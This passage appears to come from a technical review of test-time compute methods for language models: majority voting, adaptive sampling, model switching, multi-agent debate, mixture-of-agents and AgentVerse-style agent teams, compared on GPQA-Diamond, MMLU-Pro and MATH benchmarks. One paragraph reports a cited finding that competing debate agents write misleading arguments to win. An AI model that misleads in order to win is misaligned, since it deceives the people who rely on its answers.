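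Always choosing the best number of samples for each question would bring Qwen's accuracy to 48.6% and Llama's to 44.0%. These figures are somewhat too high because Bahuguna chose the best number and scored it on the same samples. They still show that accuracy could be much higher than with a fixed number of samples, if there were a way to tell which questions to vote on.

Reasoning makes a model's errors rarer, but it makes the remaining ones harder to outvote. Althoubi ran Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on and off, so that nothing else about the model differed. On GPQA-Diamond, reasoning cut the share of questions on which fewer than half the samples were right from 47.0% to 33.9% with the 8B version, and from 38.8% to 27.3% with the 32B version. But two wrong answers to the same question from the 8B version matched 77% of the time with reasoning on and 65% with it off. If they were spread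 evenly over the three wrong options, they would match a third of the time. Across all five of the study's tests, when reasoning models had some right answers but fewer than half, the vote picked the right answer only about 10% of the time.

When a model is already near the ceiling of a test, its accuracy barely rises with more samples. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) ran Google's Gemini 2.5 models on two easier tests. On HotpotQA, which asks questions that combine facts from several documents, going from 1 to 20 samples raised Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's accuracy by 0.4 points, or one question out of 250. On MATH-500, a selection of 500 problems from MATH, Flash-Lite's accuracy stopped rising at about 10 samples and fell slightly after 15. The stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 98% to 99.2% with three samples and 99.6% with 15.

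Self-consistency raised Pro's score by 1.6 points at 15 times the cost, so Loo's conclusion that the method has become wasteful is understandable. But those 1.6 points were four fifths of what Pro had left to gain. The decline with Flash-Lite is also weak evidence against voting, because a second model read the samples and chose the most consistent answer, and no votes were counted. That model may choose less well when it has more to read.

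*Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) likewise finds that GPT-5.2 and Gemini get most of their gain from the first five samples. It reports that Claude Opus 4.5 became less accurate, with voting "breaking 23% of easy problems". This is hard to explain mathematically unless "easy" includes questions that Claude usually gets wrong. Althoubi found that voting gave a wrong answer on at most 0.2% of the questions that a model mostly got right.

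### Stopping early

Drawing a fixed number of samples uses as much compute on a question where the first five answers agree as on one where they split. Adaptive methods sample only until the winner is reasonably clear. Loo reports that Adaptive-Consistency, an early one from 2023, used up to 7.9 times fewer samples with a loss of less than 0.1% in accuracy.

Komiyama and colleagues use Bayesian statistics to decide when to stop sampling. After each new answer, their algorithm estimates the probability that the current leader is the answer the model is most likely to give, allowing for answers that haven't appeared yet. It stops when the evidence passes a threshold or the samples reach a maximum. The number of samples needed grows with 1/Δ², where Δ is the difference in probability between the top two answers, so halving Δ roughly quadruples the number. With GPT-OSS-20B on MATH-500, an average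 of three adaptive samples matched a fixed ten, and about ten matched a fixed hundred. The reduction in tokens was smaller because the questions on which sampling stops early also tend to have short answers.

Savings on GPQA-Diamond are smaller. Bahuguna drew eight samples, accepted the leading answer if at least three quarters of them agreed on it, and otherwise voted with 64. This used an average of 40 samples per question with Qwen and 46 with Llama, and accuracy stayed within 0.2 points of the full vote. *EMS* (2026), another early-stopping method, gained 1.52 points on GPQA, or three questions out of 198, when its pool grew from 9 agents to 13 and used 29.9% more tokens.

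Early stopping reduces the number of samples a vote needs, but it doesn't make the model's most likely answer more likely to be correct. In the two-group example, an algorithm that always found the most likely answer would score 50%, less than a single sample would. Agreement among samples is also not a reliable sign of a correct answer on hard science questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had an average agreement of 0.89 on GPQA, the highest of the models tested, but the correlation between agreement and a correct majority was only 0.20. Althoubi reports that when more than 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority was still wrong 48% of the time.

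### Weighting votes by confidence

In the original paper, Wang and colleagues tested whether giving more weight to more trustworthy samples would improve the vote. They weighted each sample by the probability that the model assigned to its text, adjusted for length. On GSM8K the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain vote 74.4%. The weights made little difference because the adjusted probabilities were nearly equal.

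Althoubi tests the idea much more broadly, with seven ways of using confidence signals, eight models and five benchmarks. The signals included answer length, the number of hedging words and the model's own judgement of its answer. None of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain vote after correction for the number of tests. Five passed the usual 5% threshold before correction, but chance alone could have produced up to 14. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time, and when they differed, the weighted vote was right in 56.3% of cases. That last figure may reflect a small benefit, but so few answers changed that it would barely affect the score.

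An experiment by Bahuguna suggests why confidence helps so little. For Qwen2.5-7B, Bahuguna measured how much more probable the chosen option letter was than the next best one. Over the whole test, a very large margin was 5.9 percentage points more common among correct samples than among wrong ones. Among samples for the same question, there was no clear difference (−1.4 points, interval −5.0 to +2.2). Confidence helps to separate easy questions from hard ones, but a weighted vote uses it to choose between answers to the same question.

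### Switching to another model

More samples from one model can't correct an answer that the model gets wrong most of the time, but samples from a different model might. *Do We Truly Need So Many Samples?* (Chen, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSwitch, a method based on this idea. The method divides the budget equally among several models and samples them in order from strongest to weakest. If all of a model's samples agree, ModelSwitch returns their answer and stops. Otherwise it moves on to the next model. If no model gives a unanimous answer, ModelSwitch takes a weighted vote over all the samples, with more weight for models whose samples agree more with each other and for models with a better record.

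Mixing models can produce a correct answer even when each model alone would fail. Suppose two models each give the correct answer with probability 0.4. The first gives wrong answer B with probability 0.5 and wrong answer C with probability 0.1, and the second gives B with probability 0.1 and C with probability 0.5. A vote over many samples from either model alone picks a wrong answer. If half the samples come from each model, the correct answer gets about 40% of the votes and B and C get about 30% each, so the vote picks the correct answer.

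With GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and a limit of 16 samples, ModelSwitch used on average 34% fewer samples than the limit across six tests. On MathBench, a mathematics test, it raised accuracy from 72.7% to 79.7%, while self-consistency with the better model reached 75.3%. ModelSwitch saved the fewest samples on MMLU-Pro, the hardest test, where it used 13.4 of the 16 because the first model's answers were seldom unanimous.

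Chen, Xun and colleagues also compared ModelSwitch with methods in which agents interact, giving each a budget of 15 samples. On MMLU-Pro, ModelSwitch scored 63.2%, debate 47.6% and AgentVerse 44.8%. But debate and AgentVerse used only GPT-4o mini, while ModelSwitch also used Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku, and a single answer from the best of the three models scored 53%. Mixture-of-agents, a fairer comparison because it used the same three models, scored 52.6%. The gap of more than ten points suggests that voting makes better use of different models than having them rewrite one another's answers, at least with models of that generation. Some of the gap may come from the vote weights, which give ModelSwitch information about how good each model is.

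ModelSwitch was not tested on GPQA, but Komiyama and colleagues tried a related idea on GPQA-Diamond. They mixed five of the reasoning models in the table above, leaving out Nemotron, and calculated how often to sample each one for the best result as the number of samples approaches infinity. With five or more samples per question, the mixture was more accurate than any single model. The advantage may shrink on new questions, because the sampling weights were optimized on the test questions themselves. When they chose weights on the 2024 AIME and applied them to the 2025 exam, the mixture matched or beat its best member in 106 of 165 three-model combinations.

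## The case for exchanging answers between agents

A vote counts each sample's final answer and ignores the reasoning behind it. If two samples make the same mistake and a third avoids it, the vote returns the wrong answer, even when a reader who compared the three solutions would spot the mistake at once. Debate and mixture-of-agents let the model make that comparison.

Exchanging answers should help most when a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, give an example with three copies of ChatGPT and a cube that has a positive whole number on each face. Each corner is labelled with the product of the three faces that meet there, the eight products add up to 1001, and the question asks for the sum of the faces. The three agents first chose three different options, one of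 them correct, so a vote would have been a random pick. After reading one another's solutions, all three chose the correct answer, 31. The key step is noticing that the eight products add up to the product of three sums, one for each pair of opposite faces. The only way to write 1001 as three factors above 1 is 7 × 11 × 13, and these add up to 31.

The previous section described a question on which each sample has a 40% chance of being right and the other 60% falls on one tempting wrong option. Three independent agents disagree on such a question 72% of the time. A vote settles only 40% of those disagreements correctly, so its overall accuracy is 35.2%, and extra votes lower it further. If the agents instead discuss each disagreement and settle half of them correctly, while unanimous teams keep their answer, accuracy rises to 42.4%. Discussion beats a single agent here if it settles more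 than 47% of disagreements correctly.

Discussion can also produce an answer that no agent gave at first. In another of Du and colleagues' examples, a computer restarts 40% of the way through a download, spends 20 minutes on updates and begins the download again. Asked for the total time, ChatGPT first answered 120 minutes, and Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, answered 100. After reading Bard's solution, ChatGPT gave the correct answer, 160. A vote between the first two answers could not have produced this, though ChatGPT might also have reached it by trying again.

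### The debate procedure

Most later work on debate follows the procedure of Du and colleagues. After the first round, the program shows each agent the full text of the other agents' answers and asks for an updated answer. For multiple-choice questions, the prompt tells the agent to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice" and to examine both its own solution and theirs. The agents nearly always reached agreement in these experiments, though the procedure doesn't guarantee it.

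Small changes to the prompt affected how quickly the agents agreed. When a prompt encouraged them to trust their own solutions more, the debates took longer and ended with better answers. Du and colleagues found the agents generally rather agreeable, and suggest that training on human feedback may be the reason.

They used GPT-3.5, with three agents and two rounds in most experiments, and about 100 questions for each of the tests below.

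| Method | Arithmetic | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | 67.0% | 77.0% | 63.9% |
| One agent revising its own answer | 72.1% | 75.0% | 57.7% |
| Majority vote | 69.0% | 81.0% | not tested |
| Debate | 81.8% | 85.0% | 71.1% |

On arithmetic, debate beat the vote by 12.8 points, about two and a half standard errors by the paper's figures. On GSM8K, debate led by about four problems, which could easily be chance. The vote also seems to have used only three answers, while the debate used six.

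MMLU, an older and easier relative of MMLU-Pro, is the closest of these tests to GPQA. Du and colleagues did not test voting on MMLU because they considered the agents' responses hard to compare. That makes sense for the biographies in the same experiment, but multiple-choice answers are easy to count. Debate beat a single answer and self-revision on MMLU, though voting might have done just as well.

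On arithmetic, accuracy rose with each agent added to a two-round debate. In a three-agent debate, accuracy also rose with the number of rounds, but only up to four rounds.

### The mixture-of-agents procedure

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, start from the observation that a model tends to write a better response when it can read other models' responses, even ones from weaker models. They build layers on this idea. If *x*₁ is the question, the models in the first layer each answer *x*₁. The input to every later layer is

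*x*ᵢ₊₁ = *x*₁ + all the answers that layer *i* gave to *x*ᵢ

together with an instruction to combine the answers into one response. The instruction warns that some answers may be "biased or incorrect" and tells the model not to simply copy them.

With six open models and three layers, Mixture-of-Agents scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4o scored 57.5%. AlpacaEval measures how often GPT-4 prefers a response to that of a reference model, so it tests general helpfulness more than scientific accuracy. Combining the answers worked much better than having the same model pick the best one, which bears on the argument for interaction because it suggests that the final model does more than choose.

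The team also ran the method on MATH. Llama-3-70B scored 45.6% alone, 58.4% after reading answers from all six models (its own included) and 57.8% with another layer. Each of the six models was tried as the combiner, and each got most of its gain from the first reading. But some of Llama-3-70B's gain came from reading the answers of a stronger model, since WizardLM, the best of the six, scored 54.4% alone. Llama-3-70B's 58.4% was only four points above that, and the team did not compare the method with a vote among the same six answers.

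The method works even when one model writes all the proposals. On AlpacaEval, six proposals from one model raised the score from 47.8% to 56.7%, about two thirds of the gain from six by different models, which raised it to 61.3%.

### How the contexts grow

In a debate among *n* agents, each agent keeps the earlier rounds in its context, so it has *n*(*r* − 1) answers to read at the start of round *r*. In mixture-of-agents with *m* proposers, a model in any layer after the first reads only *m* answers.

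Over a whole run, *n* agents debating for *R* rounds read a total of *n*²*R*(*R* − 1)/2 answers, while the models in a mixture-of-agents with *m* proposers and *l* layers read *m*²(*l* − 2) + *m*. Four agents debating for four rounds write 16 answers and read 96. With five proposers and four layers, the models in a mixture-of-agents also write 16 answers but read only 55.

Long contexts take more compute and can also hurt accuracy. Du and colleagues noticed that as debates grew longer, the models had trouble processing everything and focused on the most recent answers. Summarising the other agents' answers before each round shortened the context and improved accuracy in their test. Mixture-of-agents avoids the problem by dropping older answers, but it may lose a good argument if no model repeats it in the next layer.

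### Four methods compared on MMLU-Pro

Wunderlich and colleagues provide the best evidence that interaction uses compute efficiently. They ran 34 configurations of self-consistency, self-refinement, debate and mixture-of-agents with Llama 3.1 70B on the same 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions. They repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, and with the 70B model on BBH (BIG-Bench Hard), a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks.

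At the end of each run, the researchers asked the model for its final choice and took the option it gave the highest probability. A badly formatted answer therefore couldn't ruin a method's score, as happened to AgentVerse in some of the MASLab runs.

The table gives the best setting for three of the methods, along with a single chain of thought and a much smaller mixture-of-agents.

| Method | Setting | Calls | Accuracy |
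|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | One answer | 1 | 64.3% |
| Self-consistency | 10 samples | 10 | 68.7% |
| Debate | 4 agents, 2 rounds | 8 | 70.0% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 3 proposers, 2 layers | 4 | 70.1% |
| Mixture-of-agents | 5 proposers, 4 layers | 16 | 71.4% |

Self-refinement scored below a single chain of thought at every setting, despite using more compute. Rereading alone is therefore unlikely to explain the gains from debate and mixture-of-agents.

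The most impressive result is from the small mixture-of-agents, which with four calls scored higher than a vote over ten samples and achieved most of the gain of the 16-call version. Wunderlich and colleagues therefore conclude that about five times the compute of a single answer is enough for most of the benefit. Below about three times, where mixture-of-agents isn't feasible, they recommend self-consistency.

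### Agents, rounds and layers

Debate improved with up to four agents and got worse with more. Extra rounds lowered accuracy with two agents and made no noticeable difference with more. On BBH and with the 8B model, extra rounds sometimes helped, but the most accurate debate always had two rounds. This agrees with the MASLab sweep on GPQA-Diamond, where debate also gained more from adding agents than from adding rounds.

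Mixture-of-agents improved with more proposers and with more layers. The configurations with one more proposer than layers (three proposers and two layers, four and three, and five and four) were all on the Pareto front. In each of the two repeat experiments, two of these three were on the front again.

With this rule, the number of calls simplifies to (*m* − 1)², which gives 4, 9 and 16 calls. The next step, six proposers and five layers, would take 25 calls, which is outside the experiment's range. The rule is a reasonable starting point for small budgets, but three data points are too few to show that it holds for larger ones.

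### Gains by difficulty

To measure difficulty, Wunderlich and colleagues had the model answer each question 20 times with chain of thought. They called a question easy if more than 75% of the answers were right, hard if fewer than 25% were, and medium otherwise. They averaged accuracy over all configurations in each range of compute.

| Compute, relative to one answer | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
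| 1× | 94.4% | 53.0% | 8.4% |
| 1–5× | 95.6% | 58.6% | 13.6% |
| 15–20× | 96.6% | 61.5% | 17.4% |
| Gain from 1× to 15–20×, in points | 2.2 | 8.5 | 9.0 |

More than half of the gain on medium and hard questions came with the first fivefold increase in compute. There was little room for improvement on easy questions, so a system that could recognise them in advance would save compute by answering them only once.

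Voting alone wouldn't lead us to expect the gain on hard questions, because it tends to lower accuracy on questions the model usually gets wrong. MMLU-Pro's ten options allow some exceptions, since a correct answer with 20% of the votes can still win if the other votes are spread across the wrong options. Interaction between agents may explain the rest of the gain, but the table averages over all the methods, so it can't show how much each one contributed.

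### Small and large models

Interaction between agents did not make the 8B model competitive with the 70B model. Every 8B configuration scored below 53%, while the 70B model scored 64.3% with a single answer. With the same compute as that single answer, the best 8B configuration scored about 13 points lower.

Wunderlich and colleagues also mixed the two model sizes in the configuration with five proposers and four layers. With 70B proposers, replacing the final 70B model with the 8B one lowered accuracy only slightly, from 71.4% to 69.6%. With 8B proposers and a final 70B model, accuracy was 52.9%, which is 11.4 points lower than when the 70B model answers alone. Reading poor answers evidently made the 70B model much worse, which contradicts the idea that even weaker models' answers help, at least for this kind of question.

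### How far these results reach

Each accuracy in the MMLU-Pro comparison has a 95% interval of about plus or minus 3 points, wider than the gaps between the methods. But all the methods answered the same questions, so the paired formula from the first section applies. The best mixture-of-agents answered 27 more questions correctly than the best self-consistency run. That lead is significant if the two disagreed on fewer than about 190 of the 1,000 questions, which is plausible for two methods that use the same model. Debate's 13-question lead over self-consistency would be significant only with fewer than about 45 disagreements, which seems unlikely.

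Debate and mixture-of-agents also had more chances to score well by luck, because they account for most of the 34 configurations. Mixture-of-agents was on the front at several settings and in the repeat experiments, so luck probably doesn't explain all of its lead. Debate's lead over self-consistency is much less certain.

Self-consistency stopped improving at around 10 samples, while the budgets went up to about 20. Wunderlich and colleagues report a 2.7-point advantage for mixture-of-agents at an equal budget, but they are comparing it with a method that no longer benefited from extra compute. The advantage is real for someone with a large budget, but for a smaller budget the relevant comparison is between the small mixture-of-agents and a vote that uses similar compute.

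The compute measure favours methods that read a lot. It counts the time taken by either the arithmetic or the transfer of the model's weights, whichever is longer. With the hardware and batch size the team assumed, the formulas give about 0.18 milliseconds for each token the 70B model writes and 0.014 for each token it reads, a ratio of about 12.5. The formulas also leave out the work of looking back over a long context while writing. A budget that counted both kinds of token equally could reverse the ranking of the methods.

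This objection applies less to the small mixture-of-agents. If all answers are equally long, it writes four answers and reads three, while self-consistency writes ten, so it uses less compute even if reading an answer takes as much compute as writing one. But it leads self-consistency by only 14 questions, so it should be tested on more questions before anyone relies on it.

The Llama models were quantised to 4 bits per parameter to save memory, and they were not reasoning models. A reasoning model already checks and revises its work within a single answer, so it may gain less from reading other answers. MMLU-Pro is also broader and easier than GPQA-Diamond.

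### When debate helped on mathematics

Yang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multi-Agent Debate as Test-Time Scaling*, compared self-consistency with debate, allowing each method at most 16 answers per problem. Self-consistency drew 16 samples. The debates had two agents for eight rounds, four agents for four rounds, or eight agents for two rounds, and ended early if all the agents agreed. The scores on MATH-500 follow.

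| Model | 2 agents, 8 rounds | 4 agents, 4 rounds | 8 agents, 2 rounds | Vote over 16 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 51.5% | 52.9% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 69.2% | 71.3% | 72.0% | 72.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.0% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 78.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% | 83.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 77.2% | 77.4% | 78.8% | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o | 77.2% | 79.0% | 79.2% | 79.8% |

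A vote over 16 samples is the same as a debate with 16 agents and one round, so the columns run from many rounds to one. Accuracy rises at each step for every model except GPT-4o-mini, which drops slightly at the last step. Early stopping probably explains part of the rise, because two agents agree sooner than eight, so debates with fewer agents will often have ended well before the agents had written 16 answers.

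The results on AIME were more favourable to debate. The best debate scored 4.4% against the vote's 2.2% with the 1.5B model, 11.1% against 8.9% with the 3B model, and 16.7% against 15.6% with the 7B model. The vote was slightly ahead with the 14B model and led by 3.4 points with both GPT models. Yang and colleagues conclude that debate becomes relatively more useful as problems get harder and models get weaker.

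Their explanation is that on very hard problems, a model's answers vary so much that the correct one may not win a vote, but an agent that reads all the answers might still recognise it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin. The two AIME exams have 60 problems in total, so a lead of 2.2 points is little more than one problem, even if each score for the Qwen models is an average over three runs. The explanation should also apply less to GPQA, where each question has only four options.

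Following individual debates gives stronger evidence. Yang and colleagues looked at problems on which exactly one of four Qwen2.5-3B agents was right in the first round. After four rounds, the team's answer was correct on 64% of them. A vote over the four first-round answers would have been right at most a quarter of the time, and only when all four answers differed. So the agents often recognise a correct solution when another agent proposes it.

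Yet the same model's four-agent debates scored 0.8 points below the 16-sample vote on MATH-500. Letting agents read each other's answers improved on a vote over the first four, but drawing 12 more samples helped at least as much. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) reports a similar result for 23 small models. Debates among three copies of a model overturned 42.9% of wrong first-round majorities, and mixed teams overturned more, but a vote over nine samples matched the nine-answer debates on arithmetic, GSM8K and MMLU. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) finds that debate is only slightly better than voting on average, with many wins and losses cancelling out.

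### How readily the agents agree

Debate also has more settings than voting, so a poor result may reflect poorly chosen settings. The best-known demonstration is *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023), which compared several kinds of debate with several simpler methods using GPT-3.5. With their original settings, the debates did not reliably beat self-consistency or other ways of combining independent answers.

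One of the debates, Multi-Persona, pairs an "angel" that answers the question with a "devil" that disagrees, and a judge decides between them. It was the worst method on MedQA, a set of questions from medical licensing exams. Smit and colleagues then added an instruction telling the devil what percentage of the time to agree with the angel. At 90%, Multi-Persona became the best method on MedQA. On the 376 questions they used for tuning, the instruction improved Multi-Persona by about 15% and Du and colleagues' form of debate by about 5%, but hardly affected a third form, ChatEval.

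This shows that one sentence in a prompt can change the ranking, but it is weaker evidence that debate is the better method. The tuning questions came from MedQA, so the final MedQA score is somewhat inflated. The best setting also depended on the task and the model. More disagreement worked better on a set of 50 arithmetic questions with tempting wrong answers, and the 90% setting carried over to GPT-4 but not to Mixtral, an open model. Smit and colleagues also tried 448 GPQA questions, but GPT-3.5 was too weak for a useful comparison. The methods scored between 24% and 33%, and guessing would give 25%.

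Du and colleagues' debates improved when the agents were more stubborn, which seems to conflict with this finding, but both changes moved the agents towards judging an answer on its merits. Du's agents had given way too easily, while the devil had been told to object even to correct answers.

Later work supports this reading. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) finds that Du's cooperative form of debate beats single-agent baselines on most datasets, while adversarial forms sometimes do worse than those baselines. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2025) argues that agents that compete write misleading arguments to win, and agents that seek consensus drop useful disagreements too early. The paper's alternative asks agents to cooperate by giving one another truthful and informative messages, and it detected errors better than earlier forms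 of debate.

Researchers have explored few such alternatives in depth. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, finds that most use much the same design, in which every agent reads every other agent's full answer and a vote decides at the end. Researchers settled on this design by convention, without systematically comparing it with others. The modest results for debate therefore apply mainly to this design, and a better one could still widen debate's lead over voting.

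## The case for recruiting specialist agents and repeating the loop

Self-consistency and debate follow the same plan for every question, while a recruited-agent pipeline chooses experts to suit each question and repeats the loop only when the evaluator rejects the answer. If the experts are well chosen and the evaluator is good, the pipeline uses its extra compute on the questions that need it.

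### The AgentVerse procedure

In *AgentVerse*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2023) modelled their pipeline on how groups of people solve problems. One agent, the recruiter, reads the question and writes a short description of each expert to recruit. Each description goes into that expert's prompt, and all the experts run on the same model. The user sets the number of experts in advance.

The experts then work out an answer together. For problems with a single answer, one agent (the solver) proposes a solution and the others review it. The solver revises it until all the reviewers agree or the rounds of criticism reach a set limit. For open-ended tasks, such as giving business advice, the experts discuss the problem as equals.

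Next, the agents carry out their decision, for example by running a program. A multiple-choice science question requires no action, so the answer goes straight to the evaluator. On mathematics problems, the evaluator gives the solution a 1 if it seems correct and a 0 if it doesn't, with an explanation. The run ends if the score is 1. Otherwise, the explanation goes back to the recruiter, which can choose a different team for the next turn.

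### Counting the calls

Suppose the team has *a* experts, including the solver, and goes through *c* rounds of criticism. Each round takes *a* − 1 reviews and one revision. Recruiting, proposing the first solution and evaluating the last one take three more calls, so *T* turns take at most

*T*(3 + *ca*)

calls. The simpler formula given earlier, *a* + 2 calls per turn, describes a turn in which the reviewers accept the first proposal and the solver has nothing to revise.

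With four experts and one round of criticism, a full turn takes 7 calls, so three turns take 21 and five take 35 if the pipeline never stops early. If it stops as soon as the evaluator accepts an answer, and the evaluator rejects each answer with probability *r*, the average number of turns is (1 − *r*^*T*)/(1 − *r*), where *T* is the maximum number of turns.

| Chance of rejection | Average calls, limit of 3 turns | Average calls, limit of 5 turns |
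|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 21 | 35 |
| 80% | 17.1 | 23.5 |
| 35% | 10.3 | 10.7 |

With a 35% chance of rejection, raising the limit from three turns to five adds less than half a call per question on average. The first turn uses most of the calls, and its 7 calls could instead produce seven samples for a vote. In practice, the loop may run for longer. *A Dynamic LLM-Powered Agent Network for Task-Oriented Agent Collaboration* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that AgentVerse averaged 22.5 calls per problem on HumanEval, slightly more than three full turns with these settings.

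### What a second attempt can add

The loop discards a rejected answer and the agents try again with advice on what went wrong, whereas a vote still counts a bad answer however many samples follow. One AgentVerse task asked for the rules of a number game, a program to solve it and some similar games. The team left out the similar games in its first turn and added them in the next, after the evaluator pointed out that they were missing.

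A wrong answer to a GPQA question is harder to spot than an omission like this, particularly if the evaluator runs on the same model as the solver and is misled by the same wrong option. The value of another turn therefore depends on two error rates, the chance *α* that the evaluator accepts a wrong answer and the chance *β* that it rejects a right one. Let *s* be the chance that any one turn produces a right answer, and assume that the turns are independent and that the last answer stands even if the evaluator rejects it.

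Adding a turn to a limit of *T* changes the result only if the evaluator has rejected all *T* answers so far. The extra turn then replaces a wrong answer with a right one, or a right answer with a wrong one. The net change in accuracy is

*s*(1 − *s*) × (1 − *α* − *β*) × *r*^(*T* − 1)

where *r* = *sβ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *α*) is again the chance of rejection. The change is positive if *α* + *β* is below 1, which means that the evaluator rejects wrong answers more often than right ones.

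This is the best argument for the loop. More votes help on a two-choice question only if the model is right more than half the time, but *s* doesn't affect whether another turn of the loop helps. The loop can improve accuracy even on questions the model usually gets wrong, provided the evaluator is better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The table below shows accuracy for three evaluators with invented error rates, if each turn has a 50% chance of producing the right answer.

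| Evaluator | Accepts wrong answers | Rejects right answers | 1 turn | 3 turns | 5 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 40% | 10% | 50.0% | 66.9% | 68.9% |
| Lenient | 70% | 20% | 50.0% | 53.1% | 53.3% |
| Misled | 70% | 50% | 50.0% | 43.0% | 41.9% |

Nearly all of the change comes by the third turn, because each extra turn has *r* times the effect of the one before. Even with the useful evaluator, going from three turns to five adds 2.1 points, or about four questions on GPQA-Diamond. In the MASLab sweep, AgentVerse improved most at this step. A very accurate evaluator could produce a large gain there, but it would have produced an even larger one in the first three turns, and AgentVerse's scores of around 50% leave little room for that. This is another reason to suspect that the jump was partly luck.

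The same evaluator may be useful on some questions and misled on others. If half the questions on a test had the useful evaluator and half the misled one, accuracy would rise from 50.0% with one turn to 54.9% with three and 55.4% with five. Real turns are also not independent, because good advice should make the next attempt better than the first, and a solver told that its right answer is wrong will probably look for a different one.

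### The loop without the team

Chen, Su and colleagues also ran a "solo" version of AgentVerse, which keeps the recruiter and the evaluator but has only one agent work out the answer. Comparing it with the full team helps separate the effect of the loop from the effect of the discussion.

| Test | Model | Chain of thought | Solo | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | GPT-3.5 | 80.4% | 82.4% | 80.8% |
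| School mathematics | GPT-4 | 95.2% | 96.0% | 95.2% |
| Logic grid puzzles | GPT-4 | 59.5% | 64.0% | 66.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | GPT-3.5 | 73.8% | 74.4% | 75.6% |
| HumanEval (programming) | GPT-4 | 83.5% | 87.2% | 89.0% |

On HumanEval with GPT-4, the solo version solved six more of the 164 problems than chain of thought, and the team solved three more than the solo version. In this experiment, an extra agent wrote tests for each program, and the evaluator saw the results of running them. Those results are much better evidence than a model's opinion of its own work, and GPQA questions have no comparable check.

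The logic puzzles give more reason to expect gains on closed questions, because the pipeline gained 7 points on them without running any code. However, agents can check a finished grid against each clue. Some GPQA questions allow a similar check, such as whether a formula has the right units, but others depend on whether the model can recall a fact.

On school mathematics, the team did worse than the solo version with both models. Chen, Su and colleagues traced about 10% of the errors with GPT-3.5 to an agent that began with the right answer and abandoned it after mistaken criticism. They did not see this with GPT-4. They limited the mathematics teams to two agents because extra reviewers made mistaken criticism more likely. None of these comparisons includes a vote with the same number of calls, so they can't show that the loop is a better use of compute than self-consistency.

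### Dropping weak agents

If some experts do more harm than good, a pipeline could remove them. In DyLAN, which Liu and colleagues introduced, agents debate in rounds, and a separate ranking agent decides which of them continue. The run ends as soon as more than two thirds of the agents in a round agree.

DyLAN can also choose its team beforehand, without needing the correct answers, in a trial run where the agents rate the answers they read. An agent's score in one round is the sum of the ratings it receives, each multiplied by the score of the agent that gave it. The calculation works backwards from the last round, so an agent scores highly if high-scoring agents in later rounds rated its answers well. The agents with the highest total scores form the team.

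Using GPT-3.5 on a fifth of MMLU, DyLAN scored 70.5% with an average of 4.4 calls per question. Debate scored 69.3% with 12 calls, and a single call scored 66.4%. DyLAN's small lead over debate matters less than the reduction in calls, which comes mainly from stopping early. Without its two-thirds rule for stopping early, DyLAN used 13 calls and scored 70.1%. On HumanEval, DyLAN scored 82.9% with 16.9 calls, while AgentVerse scored 75.0% with 22.5.

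These counts leave out the trial run, which is reasonable if the same team then answers many questions. The MMLU comparison also lacks a plain voting baseline. Voting can save compute too by stopping once most answers agree, as the adaptive methods described earlier show, so DyLAN's saving may have little to do with how it chooses agents.

### Expert personas

AgentVerse relies on the idea that telling a model it is an expert improves its answers. Liu and colleagues tested something close to this on MATH. In preliminary experiments, teams with an algebra expert, a geometry expert and so on did not do significantly better, so the researchers gave every agent the same prompt.

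On MMLU, DyLAN started with seven candidate personas, including a doctor, a lawyer, a historian and a mathematician, and kept the best four for each subject. Across all the subjects, choosing a team raised accuracy by one point, from 69.5% to 70.5%. The gain was larger in some subjects. On college mathematics, accuracy rose from 40% to 65%, but a fifth of that subject is only 20 questions, so the gain was five questions. On clinical knowledge, the listed subject closest to GPQA, accuracy rose from 69.8% to 75.5%, or three questions out of 53.

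The chosen teams are also odd. The high school statistics team included a historian and a psychologist, and the college mathematics team included a lawyer. If personas gave the agents useful expertise, the trial run should have led to teams with more relevant experts, though the candidate list had few for any one subject. The experiment compares a smaller team with a larger one, and both have personas, so it doesn't measure what the personas add.

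A persona may change which facts a model mentions, but it doesn't give the model new ones. In an AgentVerse example about building a hydrogen storage station, the solo agent recommended finding "an optimal location", while the recruited experts recommended checking whether the soil could support the tanks. The extra detail improves the advice, but answers to four-option questions aren't graded on detail. A persona could still help on GPQA by prompting the model to try a method it would otherwise overlook. Testing this would require running the same pipeline on the same questions with and without the expert descriptions, which neither of these studies did.

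### Larger teams and pools

MacNet arranges agents in a network with no central coordinator. As *G-Memory* (2025) describes it, an extra agent on each link reads one agent's output and tells the next agent what to do with it. In *Scaling Large Language Model-based Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Qian, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran MacNet with more than a thousand agents and found that performance followed a logistic curve as the team grew, rising slowly, then quickly, then leveling off. They suggest that larger teams produce more comprehensive work because they consider more aspects of a task. That should matter more for a long document than for a choice among four options.

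MacNet did poorly on GPQA-Diamond at the fixed setting in MASLab. Huang and colleagues report that it scored 51.0% with Llama and 42.4% with Qwen, for a combined 185 correct answers out of 396. That is one more than a single call got and 13 fewer than chain of thought.

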